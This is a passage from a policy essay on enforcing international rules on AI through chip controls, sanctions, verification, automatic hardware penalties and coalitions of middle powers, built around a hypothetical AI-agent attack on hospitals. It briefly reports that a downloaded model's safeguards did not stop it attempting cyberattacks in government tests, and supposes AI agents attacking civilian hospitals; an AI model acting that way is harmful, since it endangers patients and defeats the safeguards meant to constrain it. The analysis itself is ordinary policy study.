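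Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes half a byte, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes and would fit in the memory of 18 H100s. That many chips would be expensive for an individual but not for a successful criminal group, and it is far fewer than the 750 or so at which the November rule applies.

In variant three of the hospital case, criminals ran a downloaded model against State B's hospitals. Chip controls on State A would not take the model away from them, even if State A's companies had built it. A provider could cut the criminals off only if they rented chips from it. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the government tests, so the criminals may not need to modify a model like it.

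Controls on training can still delay the next model that criminals will download. If Moonshot needs a year instead of six months to produce and publish a successor, defenders gain about six months. A government could also ask a developer to test a model for hacking ability before publishing the weights.

### Can denial enforce international law?

A government could use access restrictions to enforce international law. They would give the target a reason to comply only if the government said which breach it was responding to, what the target had to do, and how the target could regain access. The main American measures do not combine all three.

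| Measure | What triggers it | Breach of international law alleged? | Demand on the target | Way to regain access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls on China since 2022 | Destination or the buyer's headquarters | No | None about breaches of international law | A licence, now easier to obtain for H200-class chips |
| Entity List | Acting against American security or foreign policy | Sometimes, mainly over human rights | Rarely public | A request to a government committee |
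| Overseas data centre rule, November 2026 | The customer's headquarters | No | None on the Chinese customer | A licence for the supplier |
| Order on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Any foreign user | None reported | None on foreign users | The models returned for all users after 19 days |

When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it said the rule would ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented" through data centres in third countries. It described a threat to American national security, not a breach of international law. A Chinese company that complied with international law would face the same limit as one whose agents attacked hospitals. The January conditions for H200 sales depend slightly more on the buyer's conduct, since a Chinese company can improve its chances of getting the chips by screening its customers, but the aim is to keep the chips away from users that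 the US government has not approved.

The Entity List could work better. In October 2019 BIS listed SenseTime and other Chinese AI companies, citing human rights violations in the repression of Uyghurs, but the government did not publish steps that would get them off the list. A firm can ask for removal, but the committee of officials that decides must agree unanimously, while a majority is enough to add a firm. Sandvine's removal suggests that companies can be rewarded for changing. It probably helped that Sandvine wanted to keep its Western customers and that its government was an American ally.

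The EU's 2021 export regulation on goods with both civilian and military uses already refers directly to international law. It can require exporters to get a licence for surveillance technology that may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. A similar rule for chips could require officials to ask whether a buyer uses AI agents to attack civilian hospitals. The rule would still be partly preventive, because officials could refuse a licence before any breach occurred.

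Such a rule could also keep the supplier within the law. Under Article 16 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state that knowingly helps another commit an internationally wrongful act can itself be responsible. The United States might face a claim if it sent more chips to State A knowing that State A's military was using an earlier shipment to attack hospitals. A general fear of what a rival might do with AI would not support such a claim.

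Supporters of broad controls can reply that waiting for a breach would be reckless, since by then the target may have an AI system that no one can take away. This is a serious argument for prevention, but it does not make preventive controls law enforcement. A target that expects to lose its chips whatever it does also has more reason to build its own supply, and will be harder to influence after a real breach.

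In variant one, where State A's military attacked the hospitals, State B could ask chip-producing governments to stop selling chips to that military and the companies that supply its computing. Those governments would state publicly which breach they alleged and demand that State A end the operation, preserve the logs and compensate State B. Sales to those buyers could resume once independent inspectors confirmed that State A had complied. State A's clinics would continue to receive chips, as long as the inspectors could check where the chips went.

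## Whether sanctions should come last

Asset freezes, bans on dealing and chip cut-offs are the harshest peaceful tools a state has, so it seems natural to hold them back until condemnation and incentives have failed. The argument for treating sanctions as a last resort has four premises:

1. Sanctions cost the sender, the target and bystanders more than milder tools do.
2. Milder tools sometimes work.
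3. Waiting to find out whether they work does little harm.
4. Trying them first wins support for sanctions later.

A government should therefore impose sanctions only after milder tools have failed, unless waiting is dangerous, as it may be in some AI disputes.

### What milder tools cost and achieve

A narrow sanction can cost less than a generous incentive, although broad sanctions are clearly expensive for the sender and for people who had no part in the dispute. If State B freezes the accounts of one AI company with little money abroad, State B spends some staff time and perhaps loses a few contracts. A grant for safer data centres could cost it far more, especially if several states qualify. A government should therefore compare the particular measures available rather than assume that the gentler one is cheaper.

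Milder tools sometimes work, but often because the target expects harsher ones to follow. X, for example, stopped Grok from undressing people in photographs only after governments and regulators had begun to act. Drezner also found that many targets give in to the mere threat of sanctions. A state that promises to try everything else before sanctions may therefore weaken the pressure that makes milder tools effective.

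### The cost of waiting

Suppose State B can impose a sanction now at a cost of 20, or spend six months on condemnation and talks. Waiting saves the 20, but there is a 30 percent chance that State A gains a dangerous capability in the meantime, which would cost State B 100. The expected cost of waiting is

0.3 × 100 = 30,

so State B should impose the sanction now. The choice flips when the chance of the loss is 20 percent, because the expected loss is then also 20. Below that, waiting is cheaper.

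This example leaves out the chance that milder tools succeed in the meantime. Call that chance m, and assume that success removes the danger, while failure leads State B to impose the sanction after all. Waiting then costs

(1 − m) × (30 + 20),

which is less than 20 only if m is above 0.6. State B should therefore wait only if it thinks the talks are more likely than not to succeed, and by a clear margin.

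The example also assumes that the sanction works. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded about half the time when the demand was modest. At that rate, acting now costs 35 (20 plus half of the expected loss), so waiting is better again. The chance of the loss would have to exceed 40 percent to justify immediate sanctions. Urgency alone is therefore a poor reason to impose a sanction that probably won't work. Waiting six months might also reveal that State A was innocent.

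The size of the risk depends on how fast the target can move. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites data showing that the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took around four months. He recommends that states give four months' notice before leaving an AI agreement, so that the others have time to react. By the same reasoning, the target could finish building the disputed facility before six months of talks ended.

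Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how the time available to respond to a breach shrinks the longer an agreement lasts. In the model, two rival countries agree to pause the development of more capable AI when one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it resumes after one year, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, because both countries keep adding computing power while their models stay the same. A leader that takes ten months to discover the cheating would therefore be in time if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year in.

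Slow responses also shorten the agreement. In Gan's main example, both countries can find it worthwhile to comply and to pay for monitoring until about month 19. Each month the leader needs to respond after detecting a violation brings that date forward by about four months, to about month 15 with a one-month delay and about month 11 with a two-month delay.

Gan chose these inputs to illustrate the mechanism, not to estimate what the United States or China could do. In the model, a state responds by restarting its own AI development, which takes effect sooner than most sanctions, so a government relying on sanctions would have to begin even earlier.

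Speed would matter less if a late sanction could undo the damage. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, sorts the developments that could stop governments from restraining AI by how hard they are to reverse:

| Reversibility | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reversible | States refuse inspections; leaders are unwilling to enforce the rules |
| Difficult to reverse | AI chips spread to places nobody tracks; developers learn to train models across many small sites |
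| Almost impossible to reverse | Someone trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model; new methods reduce the computing power such a model needs |

Training a model is hard to undo, even if nobody has published the model. Barnett notes that developers routinely save many copies during training. Even if State A deleted every copy, it could not prove this to State B. A sanction imposed after training could still punish State A or discourage others, but it could not restore the earlier situation.

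Waiting can also make the next violation harder to find. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If the computing power needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, a violation that takes 10,000 chips today will take about 6,000 in six months. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the number of chips needed falls, finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail.

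*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) offers a parallel. It models a contest between technologies that help states build nuclear weapons secretly and technologies that detect them. It reports that when the danger grows quickly, improving detection two years earlier reduces the risk more than doubling the size of the improvement does.

Barnett adds that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance, and therefore recommends acting early. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue similarly that governments must stop a dangerous system before anyone trains it. These opinions are not independent, because Barnett co-wrote the draft agreement and all its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence (AI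 substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) could cause human extinction.

Their argument has no clear limit. If a point of no return could lie anywhere, a government could justify sanctions against almost any AI programme at any time. The case for immediate sanctions also depends heavily on how bad the loss would be. If State B expects to lose 50 instead of 100, the chance of the loss must exceed 40 percent before immediate sanctions are worthwhile, even if they are certain to work. People who disagree about sanctions may be disagreeing about the size of the loss.

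Most of the AI conduct that governments have complained about so far is easier to correct than the creation of a superintelligence. A company can file a late safety report or switch off a faulty agent. In such cases, a few weeks of talks do little harm, so the argument for using sanctions only as a last resort is fairly strong. That argument is weak when the target is close to training or publishing a dangerous model. An attack on hospitals is also urgent, because patients suffer every day it continues.

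### How long to try diplomacy

Trying milder tools first can win support, because allies are more likely to join a sanction if the target has refused a reasonable request. An injured state must in any case demand compliance before it takes countermeasures. Milder tools need not be tried for long, though. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar request, but Scher and colleagues chose a shorter period because AI developments can spread quickly.

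A short deadline also gives the target less time to move its money or stockpile chips. Some governments will oppose sanctions however long the sender waits, so waiting longer would not win their support. State B could give State A five days to explain itself and use that time to show its evidence to the governments whose help it needs.

### Threats, offers and automatic penalties

Instead of choosing between sanctions now and sanctions later, State B can announce a conditional threat at the start. For example, it could say that it will freeze the AI company's assets in one month unless inspectors confirm that the agent is off. If the 30 percent risk is spread evenly over six months, one month carries a risk of about 6 percent. Using the earlier numbers, the threat costs

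(1 − m) × (6 + 20),

which is less than the cost of an immediate sanction if the threat has at least a 23 percent chance of success. The six-month wait needed 60 percent.

A threat can deter cheating without near-certain detection if the penalty is large enough. In Gan's example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if it complies, 3.2 if it cheats undetected and 1.0 if its rival catches it in time. A detection chance of about 32 percent is enough to remove the incentive to cheat. But if the country cheats anyway, it has about a 68 percent chance of escaping detection until it is too late. That risk may be tolerable for a minor breach, but not for an irreversible one.

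The target must also believe that the sender will carry out the threat. Gan finds that a paused country will sometimes prefer to do nothing when its rival cheats. If a renewed race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the threat to resume racing is not credible for about the first six months of the pause, until safety research has made a race less deadly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement that relies on a similar threat. Other states would probably respond to a violation by ceasing to comply themselves, which would leave everyone in more danger. The threat of a sanction that costs the sender 20 is more credible.

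An early threat gives State B a month to check its evidence before it acts. But once its leaders have announced a deadline, they may go ahead on weak evidence to avoid looking foolish. They can reduce this risk by stating at the outset which findings would make them withdraw the threat.

State B can also pair the sanction with an offer. In the simple model of compliance, a sanction and an incentive that would each fail to deter a violator alone could deter it together. Scher and colleagues combine the two in their agreement, which lets member countries keep using AI chips under supervision and denies chips to countries that stay out.

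The offer is credible only if State B can end the sanction and has a reason to. A freeze that officials can lift in a day is therefore more useful than one that only a divided legislature can repeal. An offer can also help correct mistakes. If State B promises to lift the sanction after an inspection, an innocent company has good reason to let inspectors in, while a guilty one has something to hide. This works less well for armed forces, which have secrets to protect whether or not they broke the rule.

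Automatic penalties are the most believable threats, because nobody has to decide whether to carry them out. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest hardware that automatically shuts down a group of chips if it exceeds an agreed limit. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, and licences that several countries would have to renew for chips to keep working. Their draft includes neither and relies on milder forms of deterrence. Finke assumes that no such devices will exist, and expects that without them great powers will comply mainly to protect their reputations.

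The main weakness of automatic penalties is that they sometimes punish honest states. Suppose 100 states join an agreement and ten of them cheat. An alarm that detects 90 percent of cheats and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest states will flag nine cheats and four or five honest states, so about a third of the penalties will be wrong. If a state is penalised only when a second, independent alarm of the same accuracy also flags it, fewer than 3 percent of the penalties will be wrong, but about two of the ten cheats will escape instead of one.

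Baker and colleagues propose that several parties approve any enforcement carried out through verification devices. This prevents one government from disabling a rival's computers on a pretext, but it brings back the political bargaining that automatic penalties were supposed to avoid. With shared licences, by contrast, the chips stop if even one party withholds its approval. Negotiators must therefore decide whether a disagreement leaves the chips on or off. A reasonable compromise would be to automate only small, temporary penalties, such as a delay to the next chip delivery, and let people decide on the rest.

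### What proposed AI agreements would do first

Many researchers who study AI agreements concentrate on detecting violations. For example, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) leaves enforcement outside its scope. The November 2025 draft agreement and Baker and colleagues' July 2025 report on verification are more specific about what should happen after a violation is detected.

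| | Draft agreement on superintelligence (Scher and colleagues) | Report on six layers of verification (Baker and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A complaint to the accused state, with five days to explain | A request for clarification |
| Investigation | Review by the agreement's council, possibly with an inspection on 24 hours' notice | A focused investigation, then more intrusive checks |
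| Pressure | More monitoring, surrender of AI hardware, or a call for sanctions | A temporary shutdown of AI computing in extreme cases; partial penalties or threats |
| Evidence | "Credible information" for an inspection; a finding of violation for the council's penalties | Inconclusive evidence can be enough, with no fixed standard |
| Who decides | The council, initially the United States and China, by consensus | A verifier investigates, and separate "enforcing parties" impose penalties |

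In their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues reserve the term "last resort" for "protective actions", which can include sabotage and military force. Except in emergencies, states are supposed to try trade or asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council first. The draft is therefore closer to the view that sanctions should come early so that nobody has to use force.

The decision rules fit this sequence badly. The council can call for sanctions only if its members agree, so an accused member can block the call. But a single state can take protective actions on "credible evidence" of a serious violation, and the council reviews them only afterwards. A collective call for sanctions therefore needs more agreement than one state's decision to sabotage a data centre. Negotiators could fix this by excluding the accused member from the vote on sanctions, but the United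 States and China might then refuse to join.

Baker and colleagues address a different problem, which is what to do when the evidence is unclear. Most of their steps add information as well as pressure. A closer investigation reduces doubt whether or not it finds stronger evidence. Their temporary shutdown is meant for emergencies, because it stops any violation on a state's declared computers but could be very costly. It does not stop violations on computers the state has hidden.

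Partial penalties are a way to respond to a state that commits many small violations, each hard to prove. Suppose State A commits three such violations, and State B is only 50 percent sure of each. If State B acts only when it is 90 percent sure, State A faces no penalty. If State B imposes half of the full penalty each time, State A faces one and a half times the full penalty. An innocent state involved in three equally suspicious incidents would face the same total, so partial penalties should be small and easy to reverse. They should also be lawful even if no breach occurred, since State A may turn out to be innocent.

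### How much evidence is enough

Neither proposal gives "enough" a number. A simple rule is to compare the two possible mistakes. If W is the cost of punishing an innocent target and L is the cost of failing to act against a guilty one, State B should act when its confidence exceeds

W / (W + L).

Suppose failing to act would cause 40 units of harm if State A had breached the law. A brief halt to chip sales that would cause 10 units of harm if State A were innocent requires 20 percent confidence that it is guilty. A permanent ban that would cause 60 units requires 60 percent. A sender can therefore justify a reversible measure on evidence that would not support a permanent one, as long as it keeps investigating and ends the measure if the evidence weakens.

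What the evidence has to prove matters as much as its strength. Nuclear inspectors could often rely on physical measurements. Under a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, for example, they measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable method can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Methods for examining a model's internal workings do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

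Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the violation as something inspectors can count. Their draft bans training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations, and anyone who exceeds a limit without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. An accuser therefore does not have to prove what the model can do or what its makers intended. The drawback is that the ban covers harmless projects slightly above the limit and misses dangerous ones just below it.

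Baker and colleagues mention another presumption, borrowed from nuclear inspections. If a state refuses to cooperate with an investigation, others may treat the refusal as a sign of guilt, or the agreement may make refusal itself a violation. This would help State B in the hospital case, because it may never learn who launched the agent but can easily establish whether State A handed over the server logs by the deadline. Unless a treaty makes refusal a breach, State B should respond to it only with retorsion, which is lawful even without a breach.

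## Pressure on the most powerful AI states

The United States and China build the most capable AI systems, and they are also the hardest for other states to sanction. Both have huge home markets, sell things that other countries need, and can veto Security Council measures. A government with proof of a breach and a legal right to respond may still decide that responding would hurt it more than the target.

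### Who depends on whom

Bhattathiripad and Veetil measure this imbalance by simulating an end to trade between pairs of countries. They start from a table of what 50 industries in 80 economies bought from one another in 2022, and assume that a tenth of the banned trade continues despite each ban. Firms redirect most of the rest to other partners, but cannot replace 30 percent of it. A factory short of one part cannot easily make up for it with more of another, so shortages spread to its customers and suppliers. They then compare what each country loses as a share of its own output. The country that loses the smaller share has the power in the relationship.

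In the median pair, the weaker country's loss is more than four times the stronger one's. The larger economy is the stronger side in 94 percent of pairs, mostly because the same dollar loss is a smaller share of a larger economy. Some of the simulated losses are as follows.

| Trade cut between | Weaker side's loss of output | Stronger side's loss of output |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam and China | Vietnam, 11.5% | China, 0.4% |
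| Canada and the United States | Canada, 9.3% | United States, 1.0% |
| Taiwan and China | Taiwan, 7.4% | China, 0.6% |
| South Korea and the United States | South Korea, 3.3% | United States, 0.2% |
| Germany and the United States | Germany, 1.9% | United States, 0.3% |
| China and the United States | China, 1.4% | United States, 0.6% |

The model treats goods from the same industry as interchangeable, whoever makes them. It therefore does not account for the power of a country that makes something nobody else can, as the Netherlands does with ASML's chipmaking machines. It also counts EU members separately, although they set trade policy together. The Netherlands, and the EU as a whole, are probably in a stronger position than these figures suggest.

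Bhattathiripad and Veetil also found that the stronger side usually starts sanctions. It did so in 32 of the 36 decisions from 1998 to 2022 that they collected, and in 170 of 185 episodes in the Global Sanctions Data Base, or about nine in ten in both records. The United States and China made 17 of the 36 decisions, and they are stronger than almost every other state, so this result was likely in their cases. But the other senders were also stronger in 16 of their 19 cases. The four exceptions all followed a territorial or other political shock. India, for example, restricted trade with China in 2020 after soldiers died in a border clash.

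These counts measure which states start sanctions, but not which states win. They fit the idea that weaker states don't try sanctions because they expect to lose. An attack on hospitals might still shock a weak state into acting.

### How targets retaliate

A target may retaliate to punish the sender for applying pressure. It can raise tariffs, withhold exports, blacklist companies or bar people from entering. It can also act informally, by slowing customs checks or sending inspectors, and deny any connection with the dispute.

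*The United States Seeks to Counter China's "Economic Coercion"* (2023), a survey in the American Journal of International Law, lists many examples of China applying economic pressure. China stopped buying Canadian canola oil after Canada arrested a Huawei executive. It targeted the South Korean retailer Lotte after the company provided a golf course for an American missile defence system. In 2023, apparently in response to American limits on technology exports, it opened a security review of the chipmaker Micron and raided the Beijing offices of Mintz Group, an American investigations firm.

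If State B's measure is a lawful countermeasure, State A has no right to answer with a countermeasure of its own, because State B has committed no breach. This protection is limited, because State A can still use retorsion, and a powerful state has many lawful ways to hurt a small one.

Weak states retaliate too. Six of the nine retaliations that Bhattathiripad and Veetil recorded came from the weaker side. In the other three, Russia singled out small members of the coalition that had sanctioned it, for instance by banning Latvian and Estonian fish in 2015 and cutting off gas to Poland and Bulgaria in 2022. So a coalition stronger than its target can include members much weaker than the target.

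### China's responses to American measures

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, missiles and chipmaking equipment. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals in April 2025, days after the United States announced broad new tariffs.

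In October 2025 China added five more rare earths to its export controls and extended the rules to foreign-made products that contain Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with chips. Less than two weeks earlier, the United States had extended its Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. A truce in November suspended both steps for a year. Washington therefore suspended a major export control soon after China threatened its rare earth supplies, but the two governments also exchanged other concessions, so the threat may not have been decisive.

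China has since kept the threat of export controls in place. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause on the October controls by only two months, to 10 January, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licensing rules have stayed in force throughout. On 24 November China also extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons, to the United States. It kept its ban on sales to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

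China's response to the American measures of October 2026 was mild. On 20 October its Ministry of Commerce called the trade secrets listings "egregious" and said China's progress in AI had "nothing to do" with theft, according to ABC News. It promised "necessary measures" without specifying them. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" by ordering civilian agencies to stop using Chinese companies' AI products. The ministry also asked Washington to make better use of the two countries' dialogue on AI. Neither the ministry's statements in these reports nor the American measures cited any rule of international law.

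China seems to have announced no specific retaliation by early December. It had acted more forcefully in June, after the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and other companies to its list of firms with alleged ties to China's military. China then banned exports to ten American companies of goods with both civilian and military uses, according to *China hits back at US 'ban' on its tech companies with sanctions* (2026). Two of the ten, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are trying to reduce American dependence on Chinese supplies.

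The October measures may have done China too little harm to justify a fight. Trump and Xi also expected to meet in Shenzhen in November, and neither government had much reason to spoil the talks.

### Penalties for foreign regulators

A powerful state can also retaliate against the people who write or enforce rules for its companies. On 23 December 2025 the US State Department announced visa restrictions on five Europeans: Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had overseen digital regulation; Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the group that later estimated how many sexualised images Grok had produced; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index; and the two leaders of HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of trying "to coerce American platforms" to suppress American opinions, as Fortune's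 *US denies visas for five Europeans alleging American censorship* (2025) reports.

The department relied on a section of American immigration law that lets it exclude anyone whose entry could have "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *State Department imposes visa sanctions for alleged censorship*. It did not need to show that the five had broken any law, and a statement quoted in Mitchell's *Trump Bars Global Censorship Agents From Entering US* (2025) acknowledged that "their conduct may have been legal" where they lived. France and Germany called the bans unacceptable intimidation, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Sanctions Former EU Official, Others in Swipe at Europe* (2025).

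The bans were probably lawful retorsion, since international law generally lets a state refuse entry to foreigners. They did almost no harm to the United States, but an official who hopes to work, study or see family in America may now hesitate to sign a decision against an American company. Ahmed had more at stake because he was a permanent resident of the United States. A federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

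The dispute concerned social media, but the same kind of ban could target officials who enforce AI rules. So far there is little sign that the ban has stopped EU enforcement. The European Commission opened its investigation into Grok a month later, and the EU also fined Google in 2026. Bernd Lange, who leads the European Parliament's work on trade, expected the US to respond to that fine with further action (Euronews, *'Expect more action from the US after the Google fine,' Top MEP*, 2026).

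### The charge of double standards

States that accuse others of breaking the law often ignore similar conduct by themselves or their allies. China's commerce ministry made this charge in the distillation dispute, and in July 2026 it called American threats of sanctions "AI hegemony", according to Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026).

The journal survey describes a similar dispute over economic pressure itself. In 2023 the United States and five allies issued a declaration against "trade-related economic coercion". They objected to measures used in an "abusive, arbitrary, or pretextual manner", and listed sanctions and national security measures among the legitimate ones. This definition covered much of what China did but little of what the United States did. China replied that the United States was "the real coercer". The EU, which has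 more often been coerced, preferred a broader definition, based on whether a measure interferes with a government's legitimate choices.

Such selectivity can weaken the rule as well as the reputation of the states invoking it, because customary law depends on consistent behaviour. If State B's allies condemn an attack on its hospitals but stay silent when one of them launches a similar agent, other governments may conclude that the allies invoke the rule only against rivals.

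However, a state that accuses others of breaking a rule does not automatically destroy the rule by breaking it too. In the 1986 Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice said that a state which defends its conduct by claiming an exception to a rule confirms the rule. The danger is greater when states openly claim a right to do what they condemn in others. The United States lost that case and then vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply, which has made its later appeals to the Court's authority easier to dismiss.

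Defenders of selective enforcement reply that it is better than none, because a potential violator cares mainly about its own chance of punishment. Nuclear history offers some support. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argued that the American threat of sanctions deterred countries that depended on the United States from starting weapons programmes after the 1970s. The threat apparently worked even though the United States made exceptions, such as continuing aid to Pakistan in the 1980s because it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

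It is harder to show that hypocrisy weakens sanctions. In March 2022, 141 states voted to deplore Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but only around 40 imposed sanctions. Many of the others complained of Western double standards, but some also relied on Russian weapons, grain or fertiliser. The human rights research by Terman and Voeten suggests that governments are more willing to accept criticism from partners, so a state that spares its friends gives up the criticism most likely to succeed.

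In the simple model of compliance, the chance of detection had to be at least 0.83 to deter a violation. If a charge of hypocrisy means that nobody takes the sender's accusations seriously, the reputational loss of 10 disappears and the threshold rises to 0.91. If other countries also refuse to join and the sanction falls from 50 to 25, a detected violator loses only 85 against a gain of 100, so even certain detection would not deter it. A powerful sender that can impose the whole sanction alone can therefore survive a charge of hypocrisy, but a small sender that needs others to join may not.

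### What middle powers could do together

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) define "AI middle powers" as places that host no developer of the most capable models but influence how people use and regulate them. They found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions in these places were in binding law. Outside the EU, none required developers to have their models evaluated. A coalition of these places would therefore have to write most of its rules before it could enforce them.

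Joint conditions on market access are the most promising way to put pressure on the most powerful AI states. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada together have an economy roughly as large as that of the United States. They could agree to admit to their markets only AI agents that refuse, in tests, to attack civilian hospitals. Applying the same test to their own companies would make the condition harder to dismiss as a double standard.

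The EU can already do something like this. Its AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code of practice that helps developers comply with the Act, but Meta refused. Schwab and colleagues note that scholars disagree about how much such rules affect models sold outside the EU. A developer might sell the same model everywhere and prepare more paperwork for Europe. But the code's safety measures mostly apply to the model itself, and making a different model for each market is expensive, so customers elsewhere may get the safer version too.

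Governments can undo this advantage by threatening the regulator. The clearest example is the dispute over digital services taxes, which countries levy on large technology companies' local revenue. On 27 June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3 percent tax. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. In August Trump threatened to impose tariffs and limit American chip exports to countries with such taxes or similar digital rules.

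Britain, however, kept its own 2 percent tax when it made a trade deal with Washington in May 2025. Bhattathiripad and Veetil estimate that Britain would lose 2.4 percent of its output if trade with the United States ended, compared with Canada's 9.3 percent. The pattern fits their model, though two cases cannot prove that dependence on American trade made the difference. Future taxes on AI could face the same pressure. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on the use of AI models, collected in the customer's country, and discusses the objection that AI superpowers could veto it.

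A coalition could also use its place in the chip supply chain. ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, is Dutch and gets its optics from Germany. Japan makes essential chipmaking chemicals, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. If these countries acted together, they could slow AI development in either the United States or China. They could use this leverage more easily against China, because the United States protects several of them militarily. The US government could also disrupt ASML's production in return, since ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in California.

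Washington already tries to direct how its allies use this leverage. In November 2026 a bill in the US Congress proposed restrictions on trade with China that could hurt ASML. The EU's trade commissioner replied that Europe's own controls were "effective", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026).

Coordinated statements require less of a group's members, but the members must be willing to name the violator. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, promised in 2023 to share early warnings of economic coercion, consider joint responses and support the victims. It did not name China in its statement or call coercion illegal. The arrangement is also of doubtful use against American pressure, because the United States is a member.

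If the state under pressure retaliates against only the weakest member of a coalition, the other members can help that member stay by sharing the damage. Suppose a joint rule on AI agents is worth 10 to each of ten countries, and State A retaliates against State B alone, causing damage of 30. State B is then 20 worse off than without the rule and will probably leave. If all ten split the damage, each pays 3 and still gains 7. But if State A inflicts 30 on every member, sharing doesn't reduce the average loss, and all ten would do better to give up the rule. Compensation therefore works only if retaliating against everyone would be too expensive for State A.

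Lithuania's experience suggests how much governments would need to improve. China blocked Lithuanian exports in 2021 after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office there under the name "Taiwan". The European Commission allowed Lithuania to run a €130 million aid scheme for affected companies, but this was national aid, not a common fund. The EU has since adopted an Anti-Coercion Instrument, which allows it to respond to coercion with tariffs, limits on investment or exclusion from public contracts. It considered using the instrument against the United States during the 2025 trade disputes but did not.

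### A small state against an AI power

If the military of a leading AI power attacked a small state's hospitals, the small state would have the same legal rights as any other victim but far less ability to enforce them. Antigua, for example, won a WTO case against the United States over online gambling, and in 2013 the WTO authorised it to suspend $21 million a year of American intellectual property rights. Antigua never used this permission, and the United States never fully complied with the ruling.

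A rough calculation shows how many partners State B might need. Assume that each country can impose a sanction of 5 on State A, that condemnation costs State A 10 in reputation, that nobody offers an incentive, and that the chance of detection is 80 percent. For a coalition of n countries to deter a violation worth 100 to State A, it needs

0.8 × (5n + 10) ≥ 100,

so it needs at least 23 members. If State A merely ignored warnings about a private customer's agent, and gained only 20 by leaving the company alone, three members would be enough. State B should therefore ask for something modest, such as a shutdown and compensation, even if it would like State A to give up the whole programme.

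Before it acts, State B should find out which services State A could withdraw. If State B's remaining hospitals use State A's models to read scans or manage patient records, State A could disrupt them a second time, without breaking any law, by ending the service. The American order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed how fast this can happen. State B should first arrange a substitute, such as a downloadable model on its own servers.

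State B can then ask one of State A's partners to raise the case privately, and have experts from several countries examine the server logs. If State A refuses to respond, State B could publish the findings and ask its own partners to close their markets to the company that built the agent until the agent passes an independent test. A measure against one company gives State A less reason to retaliate against State B's whole economy. If criminals used a downloaded model, State B might not need to confront State A. It could offer to investigate with State A, whose own hospitals may be attacked next.
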